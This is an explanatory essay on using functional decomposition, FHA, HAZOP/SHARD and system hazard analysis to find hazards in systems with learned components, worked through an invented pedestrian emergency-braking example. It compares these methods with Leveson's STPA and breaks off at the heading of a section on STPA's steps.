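# Functional decomposition in the hazard analysis of machine-learning systems

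## Describing a system by its functions and data

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers carry it out for aircraft, chemical plants and cars, and now also for systems in which some part learned its behaviour from data. It usually produces a list of dangerous situations, with the ways the system could get into each one and the requirements that would prevent it from doing so. Because the analysis has to cover events that nobody has seen yet, the analyst needs an orderly way to search for them. One long-standing method is functional decomposition, in which the analyst describes the system as functions, divides each function into smaller ones, and records the data that pass between them. The analyst can then search this description piece by piece.

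A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, such as a death or a leak of private data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking applies its brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian in the way. The loss to prevent is the pedestrian's death. The hazard is that the car is approaching a pedestrian, so close that it needs to brake immediately, and the brakes are off. The pedestrian may still survive, because the driver may look up in time or the pedestrian may jump back. Engineers focus their analysis on the hazard because they have some control over the state of the car but none over either person. A second hazard is that the car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, where the loss is a collision from behind.

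The pedestrian detector in such a car is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. An *interface* is the place where one part's output becomes another's input. It includes the cable or file format and whatever the designers of each part assumed about the other. An *emergent property* belongs to the whole system, not to any single part. Stopping in time is an example, because the stopping distance depends on the detector's error rate, the brakes' maximum force, the speed, the road surface and every delay between the detector and the brakes. Safety is also emergent, so anyone who divides a system to analyse its safety must also be able to analyse the parts in combination.

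### Structured analysis

The notation for such descriptions came from software work in the 1970s, where it was called structured analysis. DeMarco (2002), in *Structured Analysis*, traced his own version to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he arrived in 1963 to work on the first commercial telephone switch run by a stored program. He found the specifications, which were long narrative texts, almost incomprehensible. He and his colleagues relied instead on a giant diagram that Erna Hoover's simulation team had drawn for its own use, which one colleague called "a better spec than the spec". It showed a network of nodes with information flowing between them, and some of the more complicated nodes were themselves networks.

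Douglas Ross, at SofTech, developed a stricter version called SADT (Structured Analysis and Design Technique). In *Structured Analysis (SA)*, Ross (1977) requires an author to express everything worth saying about a subject in "six or fewer pieces", then divide each piece the same way, stopping when further division would add nothing to the reader's understanding. The pieces may not overlap, and together they must cover the whole subject. Ross did not defend the limit of six with psychology, and called it "simply the right number". Each model also has a single purpose and viewpoint, which determine what is worth saying. This matters for safety work because a diagram drawn to divide up programming tasks may leave out what a hazard analyst needs.

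Ross drew each activity as a box with one side each for inputs, outputs, controls and the mechanism. Controls constrain when and how the activity happens, and the mechanism is the person or machine that does the work. For a pedestrian detector, the input is an image, the output is a set of detections, the minimum confidence for reporting a detection is a control, and the mechanism is the processor. Easterbrook's University of Toronto lecture notes (2001) list this separation of control data from processed data as a distinguishing feature of SADT. The arrows in DeMarco's diagrams don't make this distinction. DeMarco came across SADT in 1974, used it to improve his own networks, and began teaching them the next year through his friend Ed Yourdon's seminar company.

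The data-flow diagrams described in *Just Enough Structured Analysis* (Yourdon, 2006) use four symbols. A *process* turns inputs into outputs and is named with a verb and an object. A *flow* is an arrow that carries one named kind of data. A *store* holds data at rest, and a *terminator* is a person, organisation or other system outside the boundary. The analyst first presents the *context diagram*, which shows the entire system as a single process surrounded by its terminators. The next diagram divides that process into its main functions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Function 2 may have its own diagram, containing 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and each of these may have another. Yourdon recommends about half a dozen processes per diagram, but the total still grows quickly. With seven per diagram, there are 343 processes at the third level and 16,807 at the fifth.

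Division stops when the analyst can specify a process in about a page of text, equations or tables, which DeMarco called a *mini-specification*. A second document, the *data dictionary*, defines every flow and store by giving each data item's components, meaning and possible values. Yourdon considers these texts essential, calling data-flow diagrams "worthless" without the other modelling tools.

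The *balancing rule* keeps the levels consistent by requiring the flows into and out of a process to correspond to those into and out of the diagram that describes it at the next level down. Ross reached the same rule from his principle that a subject must stay the same while an author divides it. He compared a more detailed diagram to a cookie cut from dough, whose edge is by definition the edge of the hole it left. To enforce the match, he gave every arrow that crosses the edge a code, such as I1 for the first input or C2 for the second control, so that a reader can follow it between diagrams even when the layout changes. Software can run this check and find an input that somebody used but nobody declared, though the check cannot detect when two people use the same name for different things.

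By 2001, DeMarco had withdrawn part of his case for the method. He still held that partitioning is essential for anything complex and that the best partition has the thinnest interfaces. But he no longer believed in working from the top down, which he judged often far too difficult and much less of an advantage than its advocates had promised, and he now considered data flow one essential view among several. This is one practitioner's recollection, not a measurement, but it matters for hazard analysis because a system has no single correct decomposition, and the choice of where to divide it determines which interfaces the analyst will examine. DeMarco also thought the approach far better suited to control systems than to business software, and emergency braking is a control system.

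### The braking example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A simpler, invented system with round numbers is enough to show how the diagrams work.

The context diagram has one process, "prevent collisions with pedestrians", and four terminators: the driver, the pedestrians, the road and the brake unit. Light from the road and the pedestrians enters the system through a camera. The driver supplies pedal positions. The brake unit measures the car's speed at the wheels, sends it to the system and receives a braking command.

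One level down, the single process becomes six functions.

| Function | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sense | light, wheel speed | image with a timestamp; car speed |
| 2. Detect | image, timestamp | for each object found: bounding box, class, confidence, timestamp |
| 3. Track | detections from successive images | confirmed pedestrian, with current bounding box and timestamp |
| 4. Estimate time to collision | confirmed pedestrian, car speed | time to collision in seconds |
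| 5. Decide | time to collision, pedal positions | request to brake, or none |
| 6. Brake | request to brake | command to the brake unit |

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object in the image. The class is the detector's label for the object, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and the confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to the label. The time to collision is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the speed at which the car is closing on them.

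The car travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), so it would reach a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in two seconds. The camera takes ten frames a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between frames. The tracker confirms a pedestrian only after three detections in a row, so that the car doesn't brake for a stray reflection. The first and third detections are two frame intervals apart, which is 0.2 seconds or 3 metres. If the pedestrian steps into view just after the camera takes a frame, the car travels for up to another 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 metres, before the first detection. The car therefore covers between 3 and 4.5 metres before the system confirms the pedestrian, even if the detector makes no mistakes and computation takes no time.

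A single miss restarts the count. If the detector finds the pedestrian in two frames, misses them in the third, and finds them in the next three, confirmation comes with the sixth frame, half a second and 7.5 metres after the first detection.

Function 2 divides into 2.1, "scale the image", 2.2, "run the network", and 2.3, "discard weak and duplicate boxes". Under the balancing rule, this diagram must take in an image and a timestamp, and output boxes, classes, confidences and timestamps. Suppose the engineer who wrote 2.1 found that the network performs better when the software corrects for the camera's exposure setting, and added that setting as an input. The diagrams would no longer balance. Somebody would have to add an arrow for the setting from function 1 to function 2, and whoever maintains the camera software would learn that the detector depends on it. Without the check, the camera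 software's maintainer might change the setting's units and unknowingly degrade the detector.

The method also fails at function 2.2, which recognises a pedestrian in an array of pixels. The function appears on the diagram like any other process, with inputs and outputs, but it has no mini-specification. An engineer can write a page specifying how to scale an image or count three detections in a row, but developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write such a page for that task. Instead of a specification, they have a set of training images and the millions of numbers that training produced.

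### What the diagrams leave out

The method's own advocates conceded its omission of timing first. A data-flow diagram does not show in what order inputs arrive, or how many of them make one output. Yourdon lists these as questions that the notation is not meant to answer, and adds that even the numbers on the processes imply no sequence. In the braking example, the arrow from "detect" to "track" looks the same whether the tracker needs one detection or three, although the vehicle travels 3 metres further if it needs three. The tracker's memory is also hard to see. The tracker must store earlier detections to count them, but by convention a store that only one function uses appears on that function's own diagram and not on the level above.

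Hatley and Pirbhai (1987), in *Strategies for Real-Time System Specification*, stated the idealisation behind this, that every process in the model starts as soon as its data arrive and is infinitely fast. They chose it to separate what a system must do from how designers build it. A detector on real hardware may need 0.25 seconds for a crowded scene, and the car covers 3.75 metres in that time while two or three newer frames queue up behind the old one. Hatley and Pirbhai added documents to cover what the idealised model leaves out. Their control specifications describe the states a system can be in and what moves it from one to another. Their timing specification pairs each event at the system's inputs with the event that must follow at its outputs, and sets a time limit. For the braking system, an entry might allow at most half a second between a pedestrian entering the camera's view and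 the braking command.

Feedback is harder to add, because much of it runs outside the system boundary. The context diagram shows the braking command leaving the system and the wheel speed coming back in as two separate arrows. The process that connects them, the car slowing down on the road, takes place among the terminators, and Yourdon states that relationships between terminators do not appear in the model. Suppose that function 4 estimates the distance to a pedestrian from how low the feet appear in the image. When the car brakes, its front dips and the camera points lower, so the pedestrian appears higher in the image, as someone farther away would. The estimated time to collision grows, and function 5 withdraws its braking request. The front of the car then rises and the estimate shrinks again. The car brakes in pulses as it approaches the pedestrian, even though each function meets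 its specification. Yourdon recommends moving terminators inside the system and modelling them as processes if a relationship between them is essential. In principle this covers the braking example, but only if the analyst already suspects that the relationship exists.

Some causes affect several functions, or several uses of the same function, without following any arrow in the diagram. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That figure no longer holds when low sun shines on the lens, because the detector may miss the pedestrian in every frame while the glare lasts. The driver, who was supposed to notice what the detector missed, is looking into the same sun. A shared power supply or clock can invalidate the calculation in the same way, and a diagram of functions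 and data has no symbol for any of these causes.

The last omission concerns the assumptions behind each data item. In Yourdon's example from office software, the same ten digits mean one thing on a flow named "phone number" and another on a flow named "valid phone number", after a process has checked them. Similarly, a bounding box's meaning changes between "detect" and "track", from a possible pedestrian to a confirmed one, while its four coordinates stay the same. The timestamp may record when the camera took the image or when the detector finished with it, and a difference of one frame puts the pedestrian 1.5 metres from where function 4 places them. A confidence of 0.9 can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten such boxes contain a pedestrian.

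A careful author can write all this into the data dictionary, but the conventions of the notation discourage it. Ross told authors to leave obvious inputs off an activity diagram because readers can assume that whatever the activity needs will be there. This makes diagrams easier to read, but obvious inputs are among the first things a hazard analyst should write down, since the braking system needs daylight, a clean lens and a flat road and sometimes will not get them.

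Assumptions can conflict even when every part works. Suppose the detector must find a visible pedestrian in at least 60 per cent of frames, and the tracker must confirm a pedestrian after three detections in a row. As a pedestrian walks past a row of parked cars, the detector repeatedly succeeds twice and then misses once. Its rate of 67 per cent meets the requirement. The tracker also counts correctly, but it never receives three detections in a row, so it never confirms the pedestrian. This is an *interface hazard*, which arises because the parts do not fit together even though each meets its own requirement.

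### Three disputed questions

Safety engineers disagree about how to use a description of this kind when it includes a learned component. Some work through it function by function, using FHA (functional hazard assessment) to identify what follows if each function fails or misbehaves, or HAZOP (hazard and operability study) to apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "wrong" to each part or flow. Others use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is presented as an alternative to decomposition, to look for unsafe commands in a model of who controls what. Still others would set a safety requirement for the detector without decomposing it further, extend the analysis to its training and the layers of its network, or put most of their effort into testing the finished car.

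Much of the disagreement is factual, starting with whether hazards are concentrated at interfaces. The arrows of a data-flow diagram are a good place to search if most hazards resemble the detector and tracker that never confirm anyone, but they matter less if most hazards sit inside a single function, as when a detector fails to recognise people in wheelchairs. It is also unclear which methods find interface hazards when analysts apply them to real designs, and how much effort they take. The remaining dispute is whether the trained network in function 2.2, where the mini-specification should be, has parts with functions of their own that an analyst could name, draw and examine one at a time, or whether decomposition has to stop at the network's edge.

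## The case for analysing hazards function by function

Function-by-function hazard analysis starts from the consequences of a function's failure, which engineers can work out without knowing how the function works. The analysis can therefore include a learned component as well as a brake valve. The pedestrian detector, for example, has no mini-specification, but any engineer can write down what happens to the car if the detector misses someone.

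The main argument for analysing hazards function by function is that a list of functions makes the search systematic. The braking example has six functions with six flows between them. If an analyst considers three kinds of failure for each function and six kinds of error for each flow, there are 54 entries to fill in, and a reviewer can see which ones are blank. An engineer who thinks about what might go wrong without such a list can't offer the same evidence of coverage. Every entry also has an owner. A function's failures belong to the team that builds it, and a flow's errors concern the teams at both ends. Teams that test only their own parts can easily overlook the interfaces, but the diagram shows these as arrows, which the analyst can examine one by one.

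### Functional hazard assessment

Civil aviation engineers analyse hazards function by function through functional hazard assessment (FHA). Their guidelines are SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems* (2023), first published in 1996, which have a European counterpart, ED-135. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how manufacturers can show the agency that an aircraft's systems are safe, and recognises the SAE methods as a valid way to do so.

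The analyst first lists what the aircraft does, ignoring which equipment does it. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, based on the SAE guidelines, has six top-level functions, including "control thrust" and "control aircraft on the ground". Controlling the aircraft on the ground includes decelerating it. The analyst then names the *failure conditions*, or ways deceleration can go wrong: the aircraft cannot slow down, slows down too little, or slows down when it should not.

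The effect of a failure condition depends on the phase of operation and on whether the crew knows about the failure. If an aircraft cannot slow down after landing and the crew had no warning, it runs off the runway at high speed. On a taxiway, the same failure causes a low-speed collision with a terminal or a vehicle. A crew warned before landing can choose a more suitable airport and prepare the passengers, and a crew warned while taxiing can steer clear of obstacles. The analyst therefore knows, before anyone has designed the brakes, that the aircraft needs a brake warning.

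Each effect belongs to a severity class, and each class has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur. The FAA uses these limits, with a further class for conditions that have no effect on safety:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
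| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

In the deceleration example, an unexpected failure after landing is classed as catastrophic, but the same failure with advance warning is classed as hazardous. A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely. The numerical probability limits date back to the Concorde programme, and the FAA treats them as guidelines. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the regulator if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

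Engineers then divide each limit among the parts. They often draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure condition and works down to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. If either of two parts can cause the condition alone, their failure probabilities add up. If both must fail, and they fail independently, the probabilities multiply, so two parts that each fail too often to meet a strict limit alone can meet it together.

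Carmakers rank hazards differently, using the standard ISO 26262, but the same steps work for the braking example. Suppose the manufacturer requires the detector and tracker to confirm a pedestrian within half a second, and accepts one failure in 10,000 encounters. The camera captures five frames in that time. Any three consecutive frames out of the five include the middle one, so missing the pedestrian in that frame alone causes a failure. The detector must therefore miss a visible pedestrian in at most about one frame in 10,000. The detector from the earlier example misses one frame in ten, so the system would fail to confirm one pedestrian in eight on time.

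The allocation also shows that changing the tracker would be easier. If the tracker accepted any three detections out of five, it would fail only if the detector missed at least three of the five frames, so the detector could miss about one frame in fifty. The looser rule would let more stray reflections through, which makes the other failure condition, braking on a clear road, more likely. Both figures assume that misses are independent.

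Mistakes in an FHA carry through to every later step. *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, points out that a poor FHA can produce the wrong requirements, which leave a system unsafe even after rigorous testing.

### Starting from the parts instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the parts and the known ways each can fail, then traces the effects upward. In the braking example, a corroded camera connector cuts off the image, the detector finds nobody, and the car does not brake. The method suits parts with a record of past failures, but the FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA impractical for modern microcircuits. It also warns that analysts typically identify only the dominant failure modes and can miss obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats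 the monitor meant to catch it.

A trained network is harder still to analyse in this way. Its parameters do not wear out, and when it misses a pedestrian there is usually no broken part. An FHA avoids this difficulty because the analyst works from hypothetical failures. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes the method under an older name, functional failure analysis, with three prompts: the system does not provide the function, provides it when it is not needed, or provides it incorrectly. An analyst can apply all three to the function "detect" without examining the network's internals.

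Pumfrey adds that a prompt can have several meanings. A function that runs continuously can fail once, repeatedly or permanently, with different effects. One missed frame delays the tracker's confirmation, while a miss in every third frame prevents it, which is the interface hazard described earlier. An analyst working from the list of functions can therefore find an interface hazard, but only if they consider repeated failures.

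### Guide words on data flows

HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in the mid-1960s for new process plants, starts from the flows. A team of about six people, including designers, operators and an independent expert, meets to study a diagram of the plant's pipes. For each pipe, they list properties of the flow, such as temperature and pressure, and combine each property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". They look for possible causes and likely consequences of each combination, then decide whether to change the design. In an example that Pumfrey adapts from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, the team considers "no flow" in a pipe that feeds a reactor. They realise that polymer would form in the heat exchanger and recommend a low-level alarm on the settling tank.

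Pumfrey turned HAZOP into a method for software, which he named SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Data flows take the place of pipes. The original guide words were omission, commission, early, late, and two kinds of wrong value that differ in whether the receiver could notice the error. The analyst describes what should happen on a flow and decides whether even that is safe. For each guide word, the analyst then records the causes, the effects and any protection already in the design, and either justifies the design or recommends a change. For the flow from "detect" to "track", the main entries might be these:

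| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | no box for a visible pedestrian | low sun, or clothing absent from the training images | the count restarts, and if this happens every third frame the car never brakes | accept any three detections out of five |
| Commission | a box where nobody is standing | a shadow across the road | after three such boxes the car brakes on a clear road | compare with a radar |
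| Early | a box arrives before the tracker has read the previous one | a simple scene straight after a crowded one | the new box overwrites the old one, and confirmation comes at least a frame later | keep unread boxes in a queue |
| Late | a box arrives 0.25 seconds after the image | a crowded scene | the car has moved 3.75 metres, but the tracker treats the position as current | correct the position using the timestamp |
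| Plainly wrong value | a confidence of 1.7, or a box outside the image | a fault in the scaling software | the tracker can reject the box, which then becomes an omission | check ranges and report repeated rejections |
| Subtly wrong value | the lower edge of the box is slightly too high | a kerb hides the pedestrian's feet | the pedestrian seems farther away, and the car brakes late | measure the error in tests and add a safety margin |

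The subtly wrong value is the hardest to guard against. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away appear 1,000 × 1.2 / 30 = 40 pixels below the horizon. If the bottom of the box is 8 pixels too high, function 4 calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.2 / 32 = 37.5 metres. At 15 metres per second, the calculated time to collision is then 2.5 seconds instead of 2. A range check would not catch this error, because both numbers are ordinary.

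SHARD normally limits the work by discarding deviations that have no plausible cause. This helps less with a trained network, because unusual clothing, weather or backgrounds could plausibly cause almost any error in its output. The completed table shows which errors would be dangerous, but the developers have to measure how often those errors occur.

Pumfrey tried SHARD in four main case studies. One concerned a warship's missile controls, which had to stop launchers at opposite ends of the ship from firing at the same time because the missiles' paths might cross. Pumfrey had no prior knowledge of the system, but in a one-day meeting the team identified the backup data link and the way the launchers switched to it as particular concerns. This is some evidence that guide words direct attention to interfaces, although the company's own analyses had already raised the same concerns.

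In a smaller trial, Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus, applied SHARD retrospectively to a partly completed design. The analysis revealed a problem that the development team had found only in rig testing. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed the team's discovery. Pumfrey thought the single discovery distorted this figure, and judged that SHARD normally costs about as much as functional failure analysis.

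Another case study, of a car system with three redundant processors, exposed a weakness in the method. The researchers had planned to analyse only the application software, but hardware and task scheduling turned out to be important causes of dangerous deviations. They could only record these causes and leave them for other analyses. They also made much less progress per hour when one person worked alone, so the method needs at least two analysts.

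The approach also applies beyond data flows inside software. SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, suggests HAZOP guide words as one way to identify risks in the data a system uses, which for a learned component could include the training images.

### Hazards between subsystems

Standard procedures for decomposition cover interactions between the parts, although critics often object that decomposition ignores them. MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has one task for analysing each subsystem and another, called *system hazard analysis*, for the integrated design. The second task covers hazards at the interfaces between subsystems, including timing errors, human errors and failures with a common cause. It also covers cases in which one subsystem makes another less safe by operating normally, which an analysis of failures alone would miss.

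Suppose one supplier delivers the camera and detector, and another the rest of the braking system. Each delivery meets its own specification, so analysing each subsystem separately reveals no problem. In the system hazard analysis, an analyst compares the two specifications and notices that nothing guarantees the tracker will receive three detections in a row. The analyst might also realise that normal braking tilts the camera, which disturbs the distance estimate.

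Aviation has similar checks. The FAA tells manufacturers to examine each function alongside the system's other functions and those of other systems, because conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic in combination. It accepts a separate FHA for each system only where the interactions are simple and the interfaces easy to understand. Otherwise the analysis should start from the whole aircraft and include shared resources. Further analyses test whether supposedly independent failures are independent. One covers equipment installed close together, and another covers outside events, such as a bird strike, that could damage several systems at once. Low sun is such an outside event in the braking example.

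These procedures show that functional decomposition and interface analysis are compatible, but not that analysts always do both. Under MIL-STD-882E, for example, a contractor must perform the system hazard analysis only if the contract includes it.

### FHA for learned functions

US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) tried to apply FHA to machine learning in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, presented at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. They describe a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. A neural network, trained largely on synthetic images, recognises the recipient from the side. Another learned function synchronises the robots, because the recipient will leave after the first delivery and the second robot might then give its package to a stranger. They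 class any delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic.

The engineers found no gap in FHA's ability to identify which functions matter for safety. A wrong delivery is equally severe whether the recognition software learned from images or follows written rules. The difficulty comes at the next step, where MIL-STD-882E uses the severity of a hazard and the software's degree of control to determine how thoroughly developers must check the software. In the strictest category they must analyse the code itself, which Nagy and Sivapragasam think is probably impossible for a learned function.

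Their solution is to give learned functions less control. They add three columns to the FHA table, where analysts record whether the function is learned and by which algorithm, why conventional software would not be enough, and why no human or conventional system can check its decisions. In the braking example, a human check would take too long, but the car could be designed to brake hard only if a radar also detected an obstacle. This would protect against unnecessary braking but not against a missed pedestrian, which would require the radar to be able to trigger the brakes by itself.

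Nagy and Sivapragasam also propose six questions about corrupted inputs for each interface that supplies a learned function with data. These include whether the training data must cover the corruption, whether developers can find or create enough examples, and whether those examples resemble real corrupted inputs. The questions are a useful addition to interface analysis because conventional software may only need to reject a half-transmitted image, whereas a detector may need to learn from many such images. However, the proposal comes from an invented system that was still under construction, and Nagy and Sivapragasam did not measure how many hazards their additions would find.

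Mbaye and colleagues, at NASA, are more concerned about the list of functions, because ARP4761A offers very little advice on how to identify functions and different experts often produce different lists. Autonomy makes the task harder, because designers must also list and analyse functions that a pilot would otherwise perform, such as noticing severe weather and dealing with it. Severity also becomes harder to judge, because losing an unmanned aircraft over a city is much worse than losing one over open country.

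The NASA researchers propose a computer-assisted version of FHA. Software would search incident reports for hazards in similar systems, and engineers would describe the functions and their connections in a formal modelling language. A simulation would then test many combinations of faults, weather and operating conditions, and would run again when the design changed. The researchers intend this to support experts, not replace them. They acknowledge that such simulations take considerable effort to build and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. Their own early attempts did not integrate the data, models and simulation well enough to keep the analysis up to date, so this is still an untested plan.

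### Functions that nobody listed

An analyst cannot examine a function that is missing from the list. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial on the rival method STPA, gives the example of a diagram of an aircraft's functions that omits "provide indications to crew", where nothing in the diagram reveals the omission. Thomas adds that decomposition does not help to identify functions that are unsafe as designed. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes the first point, warning that hazard identification may be incomplete if the description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions.

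The procedures do offer some protection. The Ministry of Defence tells analysts to include warnings, protective functions, and functions that people perform, which would probably have caught Thomas's example. It also tells them to consider the hazards of normal operation, and SHARD has a similar step, so neither method assumes the intended design is safe.

The braking example has the same kind of gap. None of its six functions informs the driver that the camera is blind. An analyst following the aviation procedure would probably notice the omission, because the severity of a failure depends on whether the driver knows about it.

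Other gaps would remain. A careful driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow. The braking system has no function for this, so the analyst has no function whose failure to consider and no flow to apply a guide word to. The problem is greater for an AI agent that attempts whatever its user requests, because its developers cannot list its functions in advance. A completed FHA is therefore good evidence that the analyst considered every listed function, but much weaker evidence that the analyst found every hazard.

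### Dividing what is not yet understood

The software engineer Michael Jackson raised a more general objection in *System Development* (1983). He argued that working from the top down is a reasonable way to describe something already fully understood, but a poor way to discover or design anything. The first division affects everything below it, and the designer has to make it when they know least about the problem. DeMarco later expressed similar doubts about top-down work.

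In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index, one with a module for each processing step and one in which each module hid a design decision from the others. A change in how the program stored its lines of text affected every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas concluded that designers dividing a program into modules should start from the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and almost never from a flowchart.

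The braking example is divided by processing steps, which Parnas advised against. The detector, the tracker and function 4 all depend on the format and meaning of the bounding box. Under Parnas's principle, a single module would contain all three and output the pedestrian's position in metres. That would leave fewer interfaces to analyse and make the software easier to change. But it would be worse for hazard analysis, because it would hide that the distance estimate depends on where the feet appear in the image, and nothing on the diagram would suggest that a dipping bonnet matters.

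Defenders of FHA can reply that the first division need not be right. The FAA expects manufacturers to prepare an FHA early and update it as the design develops, and failures of the aircraft's top-level functions do not depend on how engineers implement them. Analysts with enough time can also examine two different decompositions of the same system. This reply is convincing for emergency braking, because stopping a car is a familiar function whatever software controls it. It is less convincing for an unmanned aircraft that watches a wildfire on one flight and delivers supplies on the next, because its functions change with the mission and, as Mbaye and colleagues note, engineers still lack safety expertise with such new systems.

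## The case for analysing control and coupling instead

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to function-by-function analysis even when the list of functions is complete. She argues that studying the parts of a complex system separately and then combining the results misses how the parts affect one another. Her alternative, STPA, examines how some parts of a system control others. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, developed another alternative, FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in several functions combine.

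### When separate study works

An engineer can weigh a large machine by taking it apart, weighing the pieces and adding up the results, because each piece weighs the same alone as it does in the machine. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which this approach works for other properties. Each part must operate independently and behave the same alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst must be able to examine the interactions two at a time and combine the results.

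In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) accepts that much of physics and structural engineering meets these conditions. Systems such as gases have too many interacting parts for this approach but are random enough for statistics. She places software, living things and many modern engineered systems in a third group, too complex to analyse completely and too organised for averages to describe well.

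A part can behave differently in a different system. A flight simulator at the University of Graz uses the same model of rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the simulator's pedals often break. When a real aircraft comes to a stop, the pilot feels its nose dip slightly and eases off the brakes. The simulator's software doesn't reproduce the dip, so pilots press harder and longer. An engineer who tested only the pedals might have ordered stronger ones, but changing the software was the better solution. The braking example similarly violates the feedback condition, because braking tilts the camera and changes the distance estimate that caused the car to brake.

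Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens by testing it alone, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. A detector that finds a pedestrian in two frames out of three may be safe with a tracker that needs detections in any three of five frames, but dangerous with one that needs them in three consecutive frames.

Leveson and Thomas support the argument with accidents in which every part met its requirements. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs indicated touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to spread the processor's workload. The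 software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. Without that signal, the software kept the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, closed, as it is designed to do in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

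An interface document does not always prevent such mismatches. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the FAA, in which one aircraft function sends others a signal named "flaps extended". The signal could mean that the pilot has moved the lever, that the flaps have started to move, or that they have reached their first position, which may take 5 to 10 seconds. If engineers change how they compute the signal, its name and format stay the same, so the other teams cannot learn of the change from the interface document. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the designers who use the signal must assess such a change, because those who supply it cannot judge the effects. Retraining the pedestrian detector is a change of this kind. The boxes keep their format, but if they fit pedestrians' feet less tightly, function 4 will calculate different distances.

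Decomposition can identify some of these causes of accidents, although Leveson and Thomas conclude that it cannot. An analyst who applied the guide word "commission" to the lander's touchdown signal would have to consider a signal that arrived during descent. The system hazard analysis in MIL-STD-882E explicitly covers subsystems that make each other less safe by operating normally. Leveson and Thomas chose the accidents to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how common such accidents are. The examples do show that engineers can test every part against its own requirements, find no fault, and still build a dangerous system.

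### A hierarchy of control

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. According to STAMP, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. Controls can include computer commands, mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures and government regulations.

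A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of the process's current state, known in STPA as the *process model*. A driver's process model consists of beliefs about the car and the road, while the braking software's consists of stored values, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead and how soon the car would reach them. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The lander's software, for example, stored a value wrongly indicating that the spacecraft was on the ground.

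An STPA analyst draws the system as a *control structure*, in which commands go down and feedback comes up. In aviation, air traffic controllers are at the top, followed by the flight crew, the aircraft's automation and the physical aircraft. People often mistake STPA for a form of functional decomposition because the diagram is hierarchical and the analyst works from the top down, starting with losses to the whole system.

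Functional decompositions and control structures differ in what the vertical direction means. In a functional decomposition, a lower box is part of the box above it, as "scale the image" is part of "detect". In a control structure, a lower box receives commands from the box above it but is not part of it, as with a flight crew under air traffic control or brakes under a driver. The balancing rule for data-flow diagrams therefore does not apply between levels of a control structure, because the information that reaches the driver does not have to match what reaches the brakes.

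STPA analysts still divide a system into parts. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) presents a self-driving car project in three diagrams. The first contains managers, engineers, safety drivers and the vehicle, the second shows the parts of the vehicle, and the third divides its driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. The third resembles a data-flow diagram, but the analyst uses it to find out how a command from the whole loop could become dangerous, rather than analysing each box separately and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas accept decomposition as a way to keep a diagram manageable, but reject it as a way to reach conclusions about safety.

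### The four steps in the braking example

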